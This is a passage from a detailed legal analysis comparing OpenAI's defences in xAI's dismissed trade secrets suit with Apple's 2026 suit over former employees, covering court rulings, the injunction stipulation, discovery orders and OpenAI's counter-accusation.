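xAI also accused a finance executive, whom it did not name, of taking his knowledge of its data centres to OpenAI. It said he had refused to sign a termination certificate, but not that he had taken any files. The version of the complaint that Lin considered in February covered eight former employees, according to Mealey's' *Judge Dismisses xAI’s Employee Poaching, Trade Secrets Claims Against OpenAI* (2026).

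All the defendants were OpenAI companies. xAI had already sued Li separately and obtained a temporary restraining order against him. The law firm Beck Reed Riden notes that the order meant the court had found xAI likely to succeed against Li.

### OpenAI's response to xAI

OpenAI filed two documents in xAI's lawsuit on October 2, 2025. In its answer, a paragraph-by-paragraph response to the complaint, OpenAI (2025) called the suit the latest chapter of Musk's "ongoing harassment", blamed employees' departures from xAI on Musk's management, and said it did not "need or want" anybody's trade secrets. In its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers wrote that xAI's employees have "every right to go where they choose".

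In the motion, the lawyers made little effort to defend Li or Fraiture. They argued that even if both men had taken source code, xAI never alleged that any of it reached OpenAI. Li had put the code in his own account rather than at the recruiter's link, which OpenAI said led only to paperwork about pay and benefits. Fraiture no longer had the code when he started work.

OpenAI said the July 13 presentation never took place. It also argued that xAI had not said which secrets the presentation contained, who at OpenAI had seen it, or how that person would have known that a job candidate was speaking without permission.

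OpenAI used two earlier rulings from the same district to explain when a trade secrets claim against a new employer can proceed. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana* (2023), an employee had allegedly downloaded thousands of files before joining a competitor. The judge dismissed the claim against the competitor because nothing suggested that the employee "took, used, or disclosed" the secrets after he started there. In *Flexport v. Freightmate* (2025), Lin herself let a similar claim proceed. The plaintiff had alleged that its former employee still had the stolen code and that his new company had launched a product with similar functions.

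OpenAI also argued that California's trade secrets act displaced xAI's two state claims, for unfair competition and interference with its business, because both depended on the alleged theft. OpenAI could not use that argument against Apple, because Apple's state claims are for breach of contract and the act expressly preserves contractual remedies.

### Lin's two rulings

xAI filed a new complaint in October before Lin had ruled on the motion, so OpenAI had to move again. Ahead of the hearing, Lin shared some tentative views. She thought the allegations about one former employee were not enough to infer that the worker had used xAI's information at OpenAI. Holding OpenAI liable on those facts would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", she said, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*.

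Judge Lin dismissed xAI's complaint on February 24, 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote (Courthouse News Service, *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft*, 2026). She found no plausible allegation that OpenAI had induced the thefts or misused what the employees took, and gave xAI until March 17 to amend its complaint (Daily Journal, *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, 2026). Belanger's headline, *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (2026), overstates the ruling, because Lin was assessing xAI's allegations and had no proof to weigh.

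xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Lin refused on March 9, saying that it should have investigated properly before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

In its third complaint, xAI focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It also explained more fully than before why OpenAI would want the secrets he knew. xAI alleged that OpenAI knew its forthcoming ChatGPT update could not match Grok 4 at complex reasoning, and that OpenAI was behind in training techniques that Li understood.

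Lin dismissed this version on June 15. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). She wrote that asking candidates about their earlier work was routine, and that if it were enough, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (blog.raed.co, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*). This time she refused leave to amend, calling it "futile" to continue (ARY News, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

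xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit on July 13, three days after Apple sued. OpenAI asked Lin the same day to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal fees. The DTSA allows this if a plaintiff sued in bad faith, which, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* points out, takes much more than losing twice. OpenAI argued that xAI had sued to discourage its employees from leaving, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).

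### The two defences side by side

| Point | Against xAI | Against Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Motive attributed to the plaintiff | Musk wants to slow down a competitor and scare employees out of leaving | Apple wants to make up for losing staff and for its trouble with AI |
| Right to hire | Employees may work where they like, and OpenAI may hire them | Tan's interviews followed normal industry practice |
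| Identification of the secrets | xAI doesn't say which secrets Li's presentation contained | Apple lists only categories |
| Individual employees' acts | Li and Fraiture may have taken code, but xAI doesn't allege that they gave it to OpenAI | Liu was helping former colleagues, and Tan asked for parts from products that had shipped |
| OpenAI's own conduct and use | The recruiter was doing her job, and nobody used xAI's secrets at OpenAI | Nobody received a specific secret in an interview, and the supplier allegation lacks detail |
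| Public tone | Hostile to Musk and xAI throughout | Respectful of Apple's reputation, scornful of its lawsuit |

OpenAI's defence differs most in how it treats the individuals. In its motion against xAI, it could call the allegations about Li and Fraiture "a smokescreen of alleged bad acts by others". In Apple's case, Liu and Tan are OpenAI's co-defendants, and Tan runs its hardware work. All five defendants filed one motion, so OpenAI could hardly use it to argue that Liu was a thief who acted alone, though that would be the closest equivalent of the argument that beat xAI. Instead, it has to maintain that Liu did nothing wrong, which is much harder to establish from Apple's complaint.

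OpenAI also handled outside documents differently in the two cases. Against xAI, it printed the recruiter's emails to Li in its answer, and its motion to dismiss relied mainly on gaps in the complaint. Against Apple, it attached text messages and other exhibits to the motion itself, which gave Apple grounds for a procedural objection.

OpenAI also makes a weaker claim for its innocent explanations in the Apple case. It told Lin that there were "more likely explanations" for what xAI described, a phrase from *Iqbal*, but MacRumors reported that it called its explanation of Tan's conduct only "at least equally plausible".

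OpenAI's other arguments barely changed. It complained that xAI, like Apple, had ignored its requests to say which information was missing. It accused xAI of sending company information to the personal devices of people who had already left, much as it now blames Apple for leaving former employees with access to its files. It also questioned the urgency of both cases, because xAI never asked for a restraining order against OpenAI and Apple waited months after its February emails before suing. Apple did later ask for an injunction.

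OpenAI's lawyers say it has no use, need or desire for Apple's secrets, according to MLex's *OpenAI calls Apple's US trade secret case 'rotten to its core'* (2026). This denial also closely matches what OpenAI said about xAI's secrets.

In public, though, OpenAI treats the two companies very differently. *OpenAI defeats xAI's trade secrets lawsuit* (Field, 2026) reports that after the February ruling, OpenAI described xAI's lawsuit as part of an "ongoing campaign of harassment" by Musk. OpenAI's August post about Apple opens by calling it "one of the greatest companies of all time" and says OpenAI would have been happy to clear matters up before the lawsuit. Apple was still a business partner, and OpenAI had hired hundreds of people who had spent years there.

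### Whether Lin's reasoning would defeat Apple's complaint

Lin's rulings do not bind Davila. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a district judge's decision is not binding precedent even for the same judge in a later case. Davila can follow Lin if he finds her persuasive, but he would have to follow a published Ninth Circuit decision in xAI's appeal.

It is unclear whether OpenAI cited the xAI rulings in August or whether Apple tried to distinguish them, though both had reason to. Coverage of the briefs in 9to5Mac, iClarified and MacRumors does not mention the rulings.

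The Next Web wrote in July that the two cases "turn on almost identical questions". That is roughly true of the job interviews, but much less true of the rest of Apple's case.

Under Lin's reasoning, OpenAI is not liable merely because it employs more than 400 people who know Apple's secrets. Davila would probably reach the same conclusion independently. In *UCAR Technology* (2017), which OpenAI cited against xAI, he struck out allegations that former employees who had started a competing company would inevitably use their old employer's secrets. Apple also alleges that departing employees emailed themselves files at OpenAI's instruction "or for its benefit". The "for its benefit" part of that allegation fails for much the same reason as xAI's claims.

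OpenAI's "Technical Deep Dive" interview is close to what Lin called routine. A candidate who explains how she selected components is discussing her past work, and an employer doesn't steal trade secrets by listening. If Apple's case rested only on these interviews, the June ruling would be a serious problem for it.

But Apple also alleges that OpenAI asked candidates to bring "prototypes" or "Actual parts" while Apple still employed them, which is different from asking engineers what they worked on. OpenAI replies that Tan meant parts from shipped products. That explanation would make the difference considerably smaller, if the judge could accept it at this stage. Tan also allegedly asked "What's the plan?" about an unannounced product, a question about what Apple intends to do next rather than the candidate's past work.

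The identity of the interviewer matters even more. OpenAI argued against xAI that nobody knew who had watched Li's presentation, or whether that person had the expertise to recognise confidential material. OpenAI can't make that argument about Tan. After his long career at Apple, he would have known that a candidate who told him about an unreleased iPhone was sharing a secret and had no right to do so. He is also much harder to separate from OpenAI than a recruiter who sends a link, because he is a senior executive who conducted interviews for the company.

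However, none of this shows that secrets were disclosed. On that point, Apple's July complaint is arguably weaker than xAI's, because xAI at least claimed that Li had given a presentation containing secrets, whereas Apple leaves the judge to infer what anyone told Tan.

The main difference from the xAI case is that Liu allegedly downloaded Apple's files while OpenAI was employing him to design hardware. Li never worked for OpenAI, and Fraiture's copying and deletion both came before his first day. The timing of Liu's downloads could count against OpenAI under the test it borrowed from *Alert Enterprise*, which depends on what an employee "took, used, or disclosed" after changing jobs.

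Lin might still want more than the July complaint alleges. Her remark about "mere possession" suggests that she would ask what Liu did with the files at OpenAI, which the complaint barely covers. She might also ask whether he took them for his job or for a private project. Apple's newer allegation that he ran its circuit designs in a simulator at work would address both questions much better than anything in the July complaint.

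Apple may also find it easier than xAI to prove that OpenAI used its trade secrets, if the case reaches that question. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that Judge Lin never had to decide how xAI could show that a stolen file had influenced an AI model. Hardware development produces drawings, test reports, supplier orders and prototypes, which an expert can compare with Apple's.

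Nothing in the xAI case resembles Apple's metal-finishing allegation. Lin dismissed the February complaint because it contained nothing about OpenAI's own conduct, whereas Apple says OpenAI itself had a supplier carry out one of Apple's secret processes. Her reasoning would not defeat that claim, so OpenAI needs its other arguments, that Apple pleaded deception without the necessary detail and did not identify the process.

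A victory on misappropriation against xAI also does not help OpenAI argue that Apple's five categories of secrets are too vague. xAI sued mainly over source code, which is easy to describe without publishing it. In its October motion, OpenAI complained that xAI had not said which secrets Li's presentation contained, but it made no such objection about the code.

Lin's rulings are most useful to io and the OpenAI Foundation, because Apple describes little that either did on its own. They are least useful to Liu, because Lin was deciding only whether OpenAI was liable. xAI had already obtained an order against Li in a separate suit. Apple sued the individuals and the companies together, so a ruling for OpenAI on Lin's reasoning could leave the claims against Liu and Tan in place.

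The xAI case also offers little support for dismissing Apple's first complaint with prejudice. OpenAI asked for the same thing in its first motion against xAI, but got it only after xAI had filed three versions of its complaint. Lin let xAI amend the second version even though she had found no allegation of misconduct by OpenAI. Apple's first complaint is stronger than xAI's, and by the end of November Apple had a longer version ready to replace it.

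## The injunction request and the October agreement

Apple requested a preliminary injunction on August 3, 2026, to prevent the use of its information while the case was pending, which a ruling on the motion to dismiss would not have done. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that the agreement both sides later signed gives that date, although some press accounts imply August 4. MacRumors' *OpenAI Posts Public Rebuttal to Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), published on August 4, also says that Apple filed the day before.

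### The four-part test

The Supreme Court set the current test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's sonar training off southern California because it could injure whales. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to succeed, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. Harm is irreparable if a later award of money could not put it right.

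The Ninth Circuit sometimes relaxes the first requirement. If denying the injunction would hurt the plaintiff much more than granting it would hurt the defendant, the plaintiff only has to raise "serious questions" about the merits, as long as it also meets the requirements on irreparable harm and the public interest. A judge can therefore grant an injunction without concluding that the plaintiff will probably win.

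The judge can also consider far more evidence on an injunction request than on a motion to dismiss. An injunction restrains defendants who have not lost the case, so Apple has to support its request with evidence, and OpenAI can respond to it. Most of this evidence comes in declarations, which are written statements made under penalty of perjury. The Ninth Circuit lets judges consider even hearsay at this stage because the parties have had little time to prepare.

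This left Apple in a slightly awkward position. In its brief opposing dismissal, Apple argued that OpenAI's defences were factual disputes for the court to resolve after discovery, MacRumors reported. But Apple's injunction request required Davila to form a provisional view of many of the same disputes before discovery had properly begun. The two positions are compatible, but Apple had the burden of proof on the injunction.

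### What Apple asked for

Apple asked Davila to bar OpenAI, Liu and Tan from accessing, acquiring, using or disclosing its confidential information, according to JURIST's *Apple files motion for preliminary injunction against OpenAI in trade secrets case*. Daily Journal's *Apple seeks injunction in trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026) adds that Apple wanted to stop OpenAI from soliciting such information, which would have affected job interviews. Apple also asked for orders to preserve evidence, allow forensic inspections and return any Apple information the defendants still had.

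Much of this was no longer in dispute, because OpenAI had accepted three of the five conditions Apple had proposed before filing, according to Apple's account in 9to5Mac. OpenAI agreed not to access or use Apple's confidential information, to halt any use or disclosure already under way, and to preserve evidence. The two sides could not agree on the other two conditions: a search of OpenAI's systems and a forensic inspection of devices, email, cloud storage and the chat services Slack and Teams. By August 3, they were mostly arguing about how Apple could check that OpenAI was complying and whether a court would enforce OpenAI's promises.

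Apple argued that it faced irreparable harm because OpenAI could build stolen knowledge into its hardware with "every day that passes without an injunction", making the damage harder to undo. The argument has some merit. An engineer who rejects a component because it failed Apple's tests may then design the circuit board and order factory equipment around the alternative, and years later a court would struggle to work out how much of the product came from Apple.

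Still, courts don't always accept that using a trade secret causes irreparable harm. In *Faiveley v. Wabtec* (2009), a federal appeals court in New York threw out an injunction against a company that was likely to use a competitor's secrets but not to publish them. Such a company has its own reasons to keep them secret, and damages can often compensate the competitor for lost sales. The decision does not bind Davila, but it fits OpenAI's position fairly well.

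The months that passed after Apple's February emails also weakened its injunction request, because the Ninth Circuit treats a long delay as a sign that the plaintiff does not face an emergency. Delay is rarely decisive by itself, however. Apple also appears not to have sought a temporary restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *JuriesAI Inc. v. Vincent Sheu* (2025) that judges grant this faster form of relief under essentially the same standard.

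### The 11 further employees

Along with its request, Apple told the court it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. Apple called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", Law360 reported.

ICTbusiness' *Apple Escalated Lawsuit Against OpenAI* gives some examples from Apple's filing. One former employee allegedly met Liu and Peng before Peng's interview at OpenAI and discussed unannounced Apple products with them. Another allegedly took screenshots of confidential documents about an unannounced product before an interview, and may be the candidate Apple had already described in its complaint. Apple also said that after it sued, several former employees now at OpenAI contacted it about returning Apple devices they had kept.

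The returned devices are ambiguous evidence. They confirm that people at OpenAI still had Apple property months or years after leaving Apple, which supports Apple's demand for inspections. But someone who had been using an old laptop to steal secrets would be less likely to return it voluntarily than someone who had forgotten about it.

The numbers also don't show that OpenAI organised anything. Eleven people are less than 3% of the more than 400 former Apple employees at the company, and Apple had only "reason to believe" that each had done something wrong. A claim against OpenAI itself depends more on whether its managers asked these people for Apple's information or knew they had it.

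### OpenAI's opposition and the sworn statements

OpenAI filed its opposition on August 31. It called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making" and Apple's accusations a "witch hunt", according to Axios. It argued that Apple was likely to lose and could not use "its own sloppy procedures" to blame others. The same day, Apple accused OpenAI of actively destroying evidence.

OpenAI had already argued in its August 3 post that an injunction was "completely unnecessary" because it neither had nor wanted Apple's secrets. This argument helps OpenAI on irreparable harm, since there would be no harm for an order to prevent. But it helps Apple on the balance of hardships, because a company that has no use for Apple's secrets loses very little when a judge forbids it to use them. OpenAI could more plausibly complain about the burden of inspections.

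The sworn evidence was strongest on what happened to computer files. Roffman, Apple's forensic expert, could examine records of the downloads from Apple's storage, which can show which account opened a file and when. But a forensic expert would not know first-hand whether a colleague had asked Liu to fetch the file or why he wanted it.

In a later brief, Apple relied on its expert's conclusion that Liu had used a trade secret file in March 2026, while working at OpenAI. The defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform, according to Bot Mutiny. Both findings could be true, because Liu could have opened a circuit design in an engineering program without giving it to an AI system. A lack of evidence also doesn't prove that he never used such a file with an AI platform, particularly if the records are incomplete. A forensic examination cannot settle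 whether the file was a trade secret, which is a legal question.

Liu and Tan could speak about their own conduct. Liu's declaration covered wiping devices and his experiments with AI. He knows best why he opened Apple's files, but he also has a great deal to lose if the court finds that he stole them. Tan, who made a statement on August 30 about clearing his personal devices, also has a great deal to lose. He knows what steps he took, but he could honestly have missed files that a forensic search would find.

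The best witnesses to the interviews would be Tan and the candidates, because forensic experts can recover a candidate's slides but not what she said about them. The best witnesses on the metal-finishing allegation would be the partner's staff and whoever at OpenAI placed the order. No single witness could swear from personal knowledge that OpenAI as a whole has none of Apple's secrets. That would take a search, which was one of the two conditions OpenAI had refused.

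### The hearing on October 14

The court had set the injunction hearing for October 1 but held it on October 14. Davila cancelled a separate hearing on faster discovery, scheduled for the same day, and ruled on that request in writing on October 13.

The judge told the lawyers he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction barring former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's proprietary information, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He’s ‘Likely’ to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was much less receptive to Apple's proposal for a forensic inspection of every device and repository containing its trade secrets, which he said sounded like a "huge ask".

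Apple's lawyer, John Desmarais, replied that Apple would limit the inspections to a small number of people. "They don't have 400 bad apples, your honor, they have a few bad apples," he said, adding that OpenAI knew who they were. The concession was sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Apple's earlier descriptions of OpenAI's hardware business as "rotten to its core" and of misappropriation throughout the organisation. Apple could reply that a few people are enough to justify those descriptions if one of them runs the hardware division.

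Davila's remark is the best public indication of how he saw the case in October. But "highly likely" described his own ruling, not Apple's chances at trial. He might have thought Apple would probably win, or that it had raised serious questions and an order would do OpenAI almost no harm. He could also have changed his mind before issuing a written decision.

The remark was a bad sign for the motion to dismiss, because a judge who is ready to grant an injunction presumably thinks at least one claim is viable. But that claim could have been the one against Liu, which was always the most likely to survive, and the remark gives little indication of what Davila thought of the claims against io or the OpenAI Foundation. He was also looking at evidence that he could not use to fill gaps in the complaint when ruling on the motion.

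### The terms of the stipulation

OpenAI agreed at the hearing not to use the alleged secrets. Apple and all five defendants signed a stipulation, or formal agreement, the next day, and Davila approved it on October 16. The Dispute Index summarises its terms.

The defendants may not access, use or disclose Apple's "confidential or trade secret information". This is broader than a ban on misappropriating trade secrets, because Apple doesn't have to show that the information has economic value or meets the rest of the statutory definition. It is surprising that OpenAI accepted this phrase, since its lawyer objected in July that a similar one was too general to search for, although it is easier to promise not to use such information than to promise to find all of it.

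Apple says OpenAI had already accepted these restrictions before August 3. But Davila can now enforce them, as MacDailyNews' *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets* (2026) notes. A defendant who breaks the agreement risks being held in contempt of court. To prove contempt, Apple would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant had violated a specific and definite order, so the broad wording could work against Apple. Apple could prove much more easily that someone had opened one of its files than that they had remembered a test result.

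**Preservation of evidence.** The defendants may not destroy relevant evidence. Anyone involved in a lawsuit already has a duty to preserve evidence, but this term makes that duty a direct order. This was valuable to Apple because it suspected that some evidence was already gone.

The defendants must let Apple's expert inspect forensic images of any device or account on which their employees have Apple information within 14 days. A forensic image is a complete copy of a device's storage. It can include deleted files and records of when somebody opened a document or connected an external drive, which an ordinary copy would miss.

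Press accounts, including Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, put the number of employees at 14. That matches the 11 further employees plus Liu, Tan and Peng, though this could be a coincidence. The inspection is far narrower than Apple originally proposed, but Apple got to use its own expert and to cover the employees it presumably considered most important. The inspection term partly overlaps with Davila's October 13 discovery order, which covered images the defendants had already collected.

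Davila declared Apple's injunction motion moot, meaning there was nothing left for him to decide. He neither granted nor denied it.

| What Apple sought | What it obtained |
|---|---|
| A ban on accessing, using or disclosing its confidential information | Yes, by agreement and enforceable by the judge |
| A ban on acquiring or soliciting it | No separate ban in The Dispute Index's summary |
| Preservation of evidence | Yes |
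| Forensic inspection of devices, email, cloud storage and chat services | In part: images of devices and accounts that hold Apple information, reportedly for 14 employees |
| A search of OpenAI's systems, requested before the motion | Not among the summarised terms |
| Return of Apple's information | Not among the summarised terms |
| A ruling that it was entitled to an injunction | No |

Apple therefore got most of the immediate protection and some of the inspection it wanted. The agreement is especially useful to Apple in its dispute with Liu, because his arbitration clause limits the court to little more than preliminary relief against him.

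### Why the agreement is not an admission

OpenAI's promise not to use Apple's trade secrets is not an admission that it has them, despite the headline of AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026), which goes on to say that OpenAI "seemingly admits" having them. OpenAI had been saying since August that it had no use for the secrets.

The inspection term gives the headline a little more support. If the defendants agreed to hand over images of devices "that hold" Apple information, they seem to accept that some devices do. MacDailyNews says more cautiously that the devices "may hold" confidential data. Even if some do hold Apple information, it could be an old presentation that synced to somebody's personal laptop. OpenAI's claim to have none of Apple's trade secrets could still be true, but it looks weaker than it did in August.

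The agreement also does not decide whether anyone took a trade secret, according to the Dispute Index. To grant an injunction, Davila would have had to explain why Apple met the four-part test. He could approve a stipulation without making findings about Apple's evidence. Mendes (2026), in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*, called the outcome Apple's second win in a row, after the discovery order. That fairly describes who got what they wanted that week.

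OpenAI had good reasons to agree whether or not it had done anything wrong. After Davila's remark, it could expect to lose, and a written injunction might have contained damaging conclusions about its staff just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued by another judge in April, had already imposed an injunction on OpenAI, io, Ive and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in a trademark suit by a company called IYO. By agreeing with Apple, OpenAI gave up the chance to appeal an injunction immediately but kept all its defences for trial.

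### What it means for OpenAI's devices

Before the agreement, ChannelNews' *Apple Seeks Court Order To Halt OpenAI Hardware Work* described a request to stop the defendants from using Apple's information, though its headline suggested that Apple was trying to shut down the whole project. None of the agreement's reported terms prevents OpenAI from designing, making or selling a device, or from hiring more people from Apple.

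Bloomberg has reported that OpenAI's first hardware product will be a doughnut-shaped smart speaker costing more than $300, according to Claims Journal. If OpenAI's engineers designed it without Apple's secrets, the agreement should have little effect on the speaker beyond the burden of compliance. OpenAI may want its engineers to record where their ideas come from, and may have to keep some former Apple employees away from work that closely resembles their old jobs.

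The terms are milder than those Uber faced in a similar dispute. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) notes that Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber over technology that a former engineer had allegedly taken, and that the case settled in 2018. In May 2017, a judge in the same district as Davila ordered Uber to keep the engineer, Anthony Levandowski, away from lidar, the laser sensors at the centre of the case. The judge also told Uber to return the downloaded files and account for who had seen them, but let its self-driving programme continue. The reported October terms do not take Tan or Liu off OpenAI's hardware work.

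The agreement would be much more disruptive if Apple's allegations are right. If a supplier is using Apple's finishing process on parts for OpenAI, for example, OpenAI would have to stop the work and find another finish, possibly after ordering tools and testing samples. The trial is not due until July 2027, so OpenAI might have to make that change long before a jury decides whether the process was a trade secret.

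## Evidence orders, OpenAI's counter-accusation and the status of the motion

Davila appears never to have ruled on OpenAI's August 5 motion to dismiss. Briefing ended on August 26. He had made no substantive ruling in the case by the October 14 injunction hearing, according to the Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, which mentions the motion but describes no argument about it at the hearing. Apple says the defendants withdrew the motion in late November, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

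### What the withdrawal means

OpenAI did not have to drop its motion to file counterclaims. In its litigation with xAI, it filed an answer and a motion to dismiss on the same day. OpenAI more likely dropped the motion in Apple's case because Apple had sent the defendants a draft of its longer complaint on November 23. A new complaint replaces the old one, so a ruling on the July version might soon have become irrelevant.

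The defendants can still argue that the complaint states no valid claim. Rule 12(h) allows them to do so in their answer, in a later motion for judgment on the pleadings, or at trial. Judges decide that kind of motion by much the same standard as a motion to dismiss.

Apple asked on November 30 to replace its complaint, and the outcome will determine which version the defendants argue against. Apple could have amended once without permission in the 21 days after OpenAI's motion, but it chose to defend the July version. It now needs the defendants' consent or the judge's permission. Under Rule 15, judges should grant permission freely "when justice so requires", and the Ninth Circuit gives the most weight to whether the change would unfairly harm the other side. OpenAI could argue that going from 104 alleged secrets to 481 less than eight months before trial leaves it too little time to prepare.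 Apple could answer that the defendants held much of the new evidence.

If Davila allows the longer complaint, the defendants will ordinarily have 14 days to respond, and they may move to dismiss again. If he refuses, the case continues on the July complaint.

### The Mac mini and the June messages

Discovery in a federal case normally cannot begin until the two sides have met to plan it. A judge can allow some discovery earlier if the plaintiff shows good cause, meaning that its need for the evidence outweighs the burden on the defendant.

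Apple's need arose largely because it did not have the Mac mini on which Liu allegedly ran the circuit simulation. According to MacRumors' account of Apple's August 31 filing, quoted in Tsai's *Apple’s New Evidence in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), the Mac mini later synced with the MacBook Liu had kept from Apple, and he allegedly told people in messages that he had run the simulation for power-conversion work. Apple found the traces on the MacBook, which it said OpenAI had provided "only recently", according to Claims Journal's *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs* (2026). It then wanted to examine the Mac mini and Liu's other devices.

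The Straits Times' *Apple says OpenAI is destroying evidence in trade secrets case* (2026) reported that, according to Apple, its first forensic analysis also showed that Liu "and others at OpenAI" (the newspaper's paraphrase) knew he still had access to Apple's cloud storage. This could help Apple connect OpenAI to Liu's downloads, but it adds little if the "others" are mainly Peng, who already knew when she joined OpenAI in April. Tsai thought there was a lot of evidence against Liu, "but Apple is suing OpenAI". Apple is suing both, though the evidence against Liu is certainly more developed.

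The accusation that OpenAI was destroying evidence rests mainly on messages from June 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, Apple says Liu told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to start using them more. Restoring a device erases its contents, and using it afterwards can overwrite data an expert might have recovered. The two may have wanted to reuse old hardware, although people who leave Apple have to return its devices, and both had left by June.

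Liu addressed the wiping in his sworn declaration. The defendants said in October that Apple did not argue that he or Peng had deleted or restored anything, but Apple makes that argument in its proposed new complaint.

Apple would need more than the messages to have Liu penalised for this. Rule 37(e) applies when a party should have kept electronic evidence because a lawsuit was foreseeable, but lost it and it cannot be replaced. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost files were damaging, require proof that the party meant to deprive the other side of the files. Apple had not yet sued in June, so Liu could argue that he had no reason to expect a lawsuit. Apple could respond that it had been asking about his devices since January.

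### The order of October 13

Davila accepted Apple's point that logs and metadata, the records a computer creates about how people use its files, were at risk of being lost, but he did not decide which side's expert was right about deletion. He called Apple's concern "well-taken" and noted that other courts had treated a risk of destruction as support for good cause. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* used the same phrase. Davila did not find that OpenAI had destroyed anything. Computers overwrite old logs in ordinary use, so the records can disappear without any misconduct.

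| Apple's request | Davila's decision |
|---|---|
| Forensic images the defendants had already collected | Granted |
| Guides, scripts, checklists and presentations from interviews of Apple candidates for OpenAI's consumer hardware group, including its robotics group | Granted |
| All LINE conversations between Liu and Peng since January 1, 2026 | Granted |
| Depositions (questioning under oath) of Liu, Tan and Peng | Granted |
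| Deposition of a fourth person | Denied for now |
| Deposition of the OpenAI entities and io | Granted |
| All research and development documents on metal finishes, power management or batteries | Denied, and left to ordinary discovery |
| Anything defined by the term "Apple Originated Information" | Deferred, because the term was "amorphous" |
| A ruling that the early depositions fall outside the normal limits | Declined |

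The defendants had five days to hand over what they had already collected for the case and 14 days for the rest. After receiving everything, Apple had 30 days to question the three witnesses.

The LINE conversations may be the most valuable item, because Apple had probably seen only part of what Liu and Peng wrote to each other. The rest could show why he opened the files, or include the request from a colleague that OpenAI says prompted him.

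Apple knows a fair amount about what OpenAI asked candidates in interviews but very little about what they answered. Davila's order covers presentations that summarise interviews or refer to Apple's technology or parts, and these might include some of the answers.

In a company deposition, the company chooses people to testify about what it knows, and their answers count as the company's own. One topic Davila allowed was the roles and responsibilities of Tan, Liu, Peng and a fourth person whose name the court redacted. The answers could show who Liu's superiors were and which OpenAI entity employs him and Tan. Apple needs this information to connect their conduct to a particular company.

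In the order, Davila also agreed with OpenAI that Apple's requests were still "quite broad" and that complying would be onerous. OpenAI had accused Apple of wanting to rummage through a competitor's files. Davila called that objection "not entirely frivolous" but gave it limited weight because Apple had already provided a preliminary list of its alleged secrets.

Because he refused to order production of the research documents, the metal-finishing allegation is roughly where it was, and Apple has to wait for ordinary discovery to find out what OpenAI ordered from the supplier. Apple also has to decide when to question the witnesses. The federal rules normally limit each side to ten depositions and each witness to one deposition of up to seven hours, so questioning Tan early may use up Apple's only chance to question him before trial.

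Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports, citing 9to5Mac, that Apple had won broader access to evidence by late November. This may refer to the October 13 order or a later one.

Neither side has published results from the forensic inspections the defendants agreed to in October. Apple's new account of Tan's copied laptop comes closest. The defendants had to make the images available by about the end of October, and Apple raised the laptop with OpenAI on November 12. The timing suggests some of the new material came from the inspections or the discovery order, though Apple may have found part of it in its own records.

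### OpenAI's accusation against Apple

A few hours before the October 14 hearing, OpenAI told the court that Apple might have OpenAI's secrets. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused a former employee of sending more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts. OpenAI said the man had left Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. The public copy of the filing does not name him.

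OpenAI said the files included detailed images of an unreleased device, engineering and manufacturing data, supplier information, standards for cosmetic finishes, and reports on how to coat and seal components. He allegedly sent some of them just after midnight in Singapore on June 2, 2026, his last day. OpenAI also said he had presented its product plans to senior Apple executives. It said it had discovered all this through a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit, and it asked Davila for time to find out whether Apple had or used the information, Law360 reported.

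Apple replied the same day that it had been unable to find any confidential OpenAI information as of October 12. It said it has policies against using a former employer's secrets and that OpenAI was trying to distract from the evidence against OpenAI's own staff. Apple also complained that OpenAI had filed without notice, but it was evidently searching before the filing, so it must have known something about the accusation by then.

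Apple's answer resembles OpenAI's first response in July, when OpenAI said it knew of no evidence for Apple's allegations. Each company was describing what it had found so far, and a company would not know what is in a personal account it has not searched.

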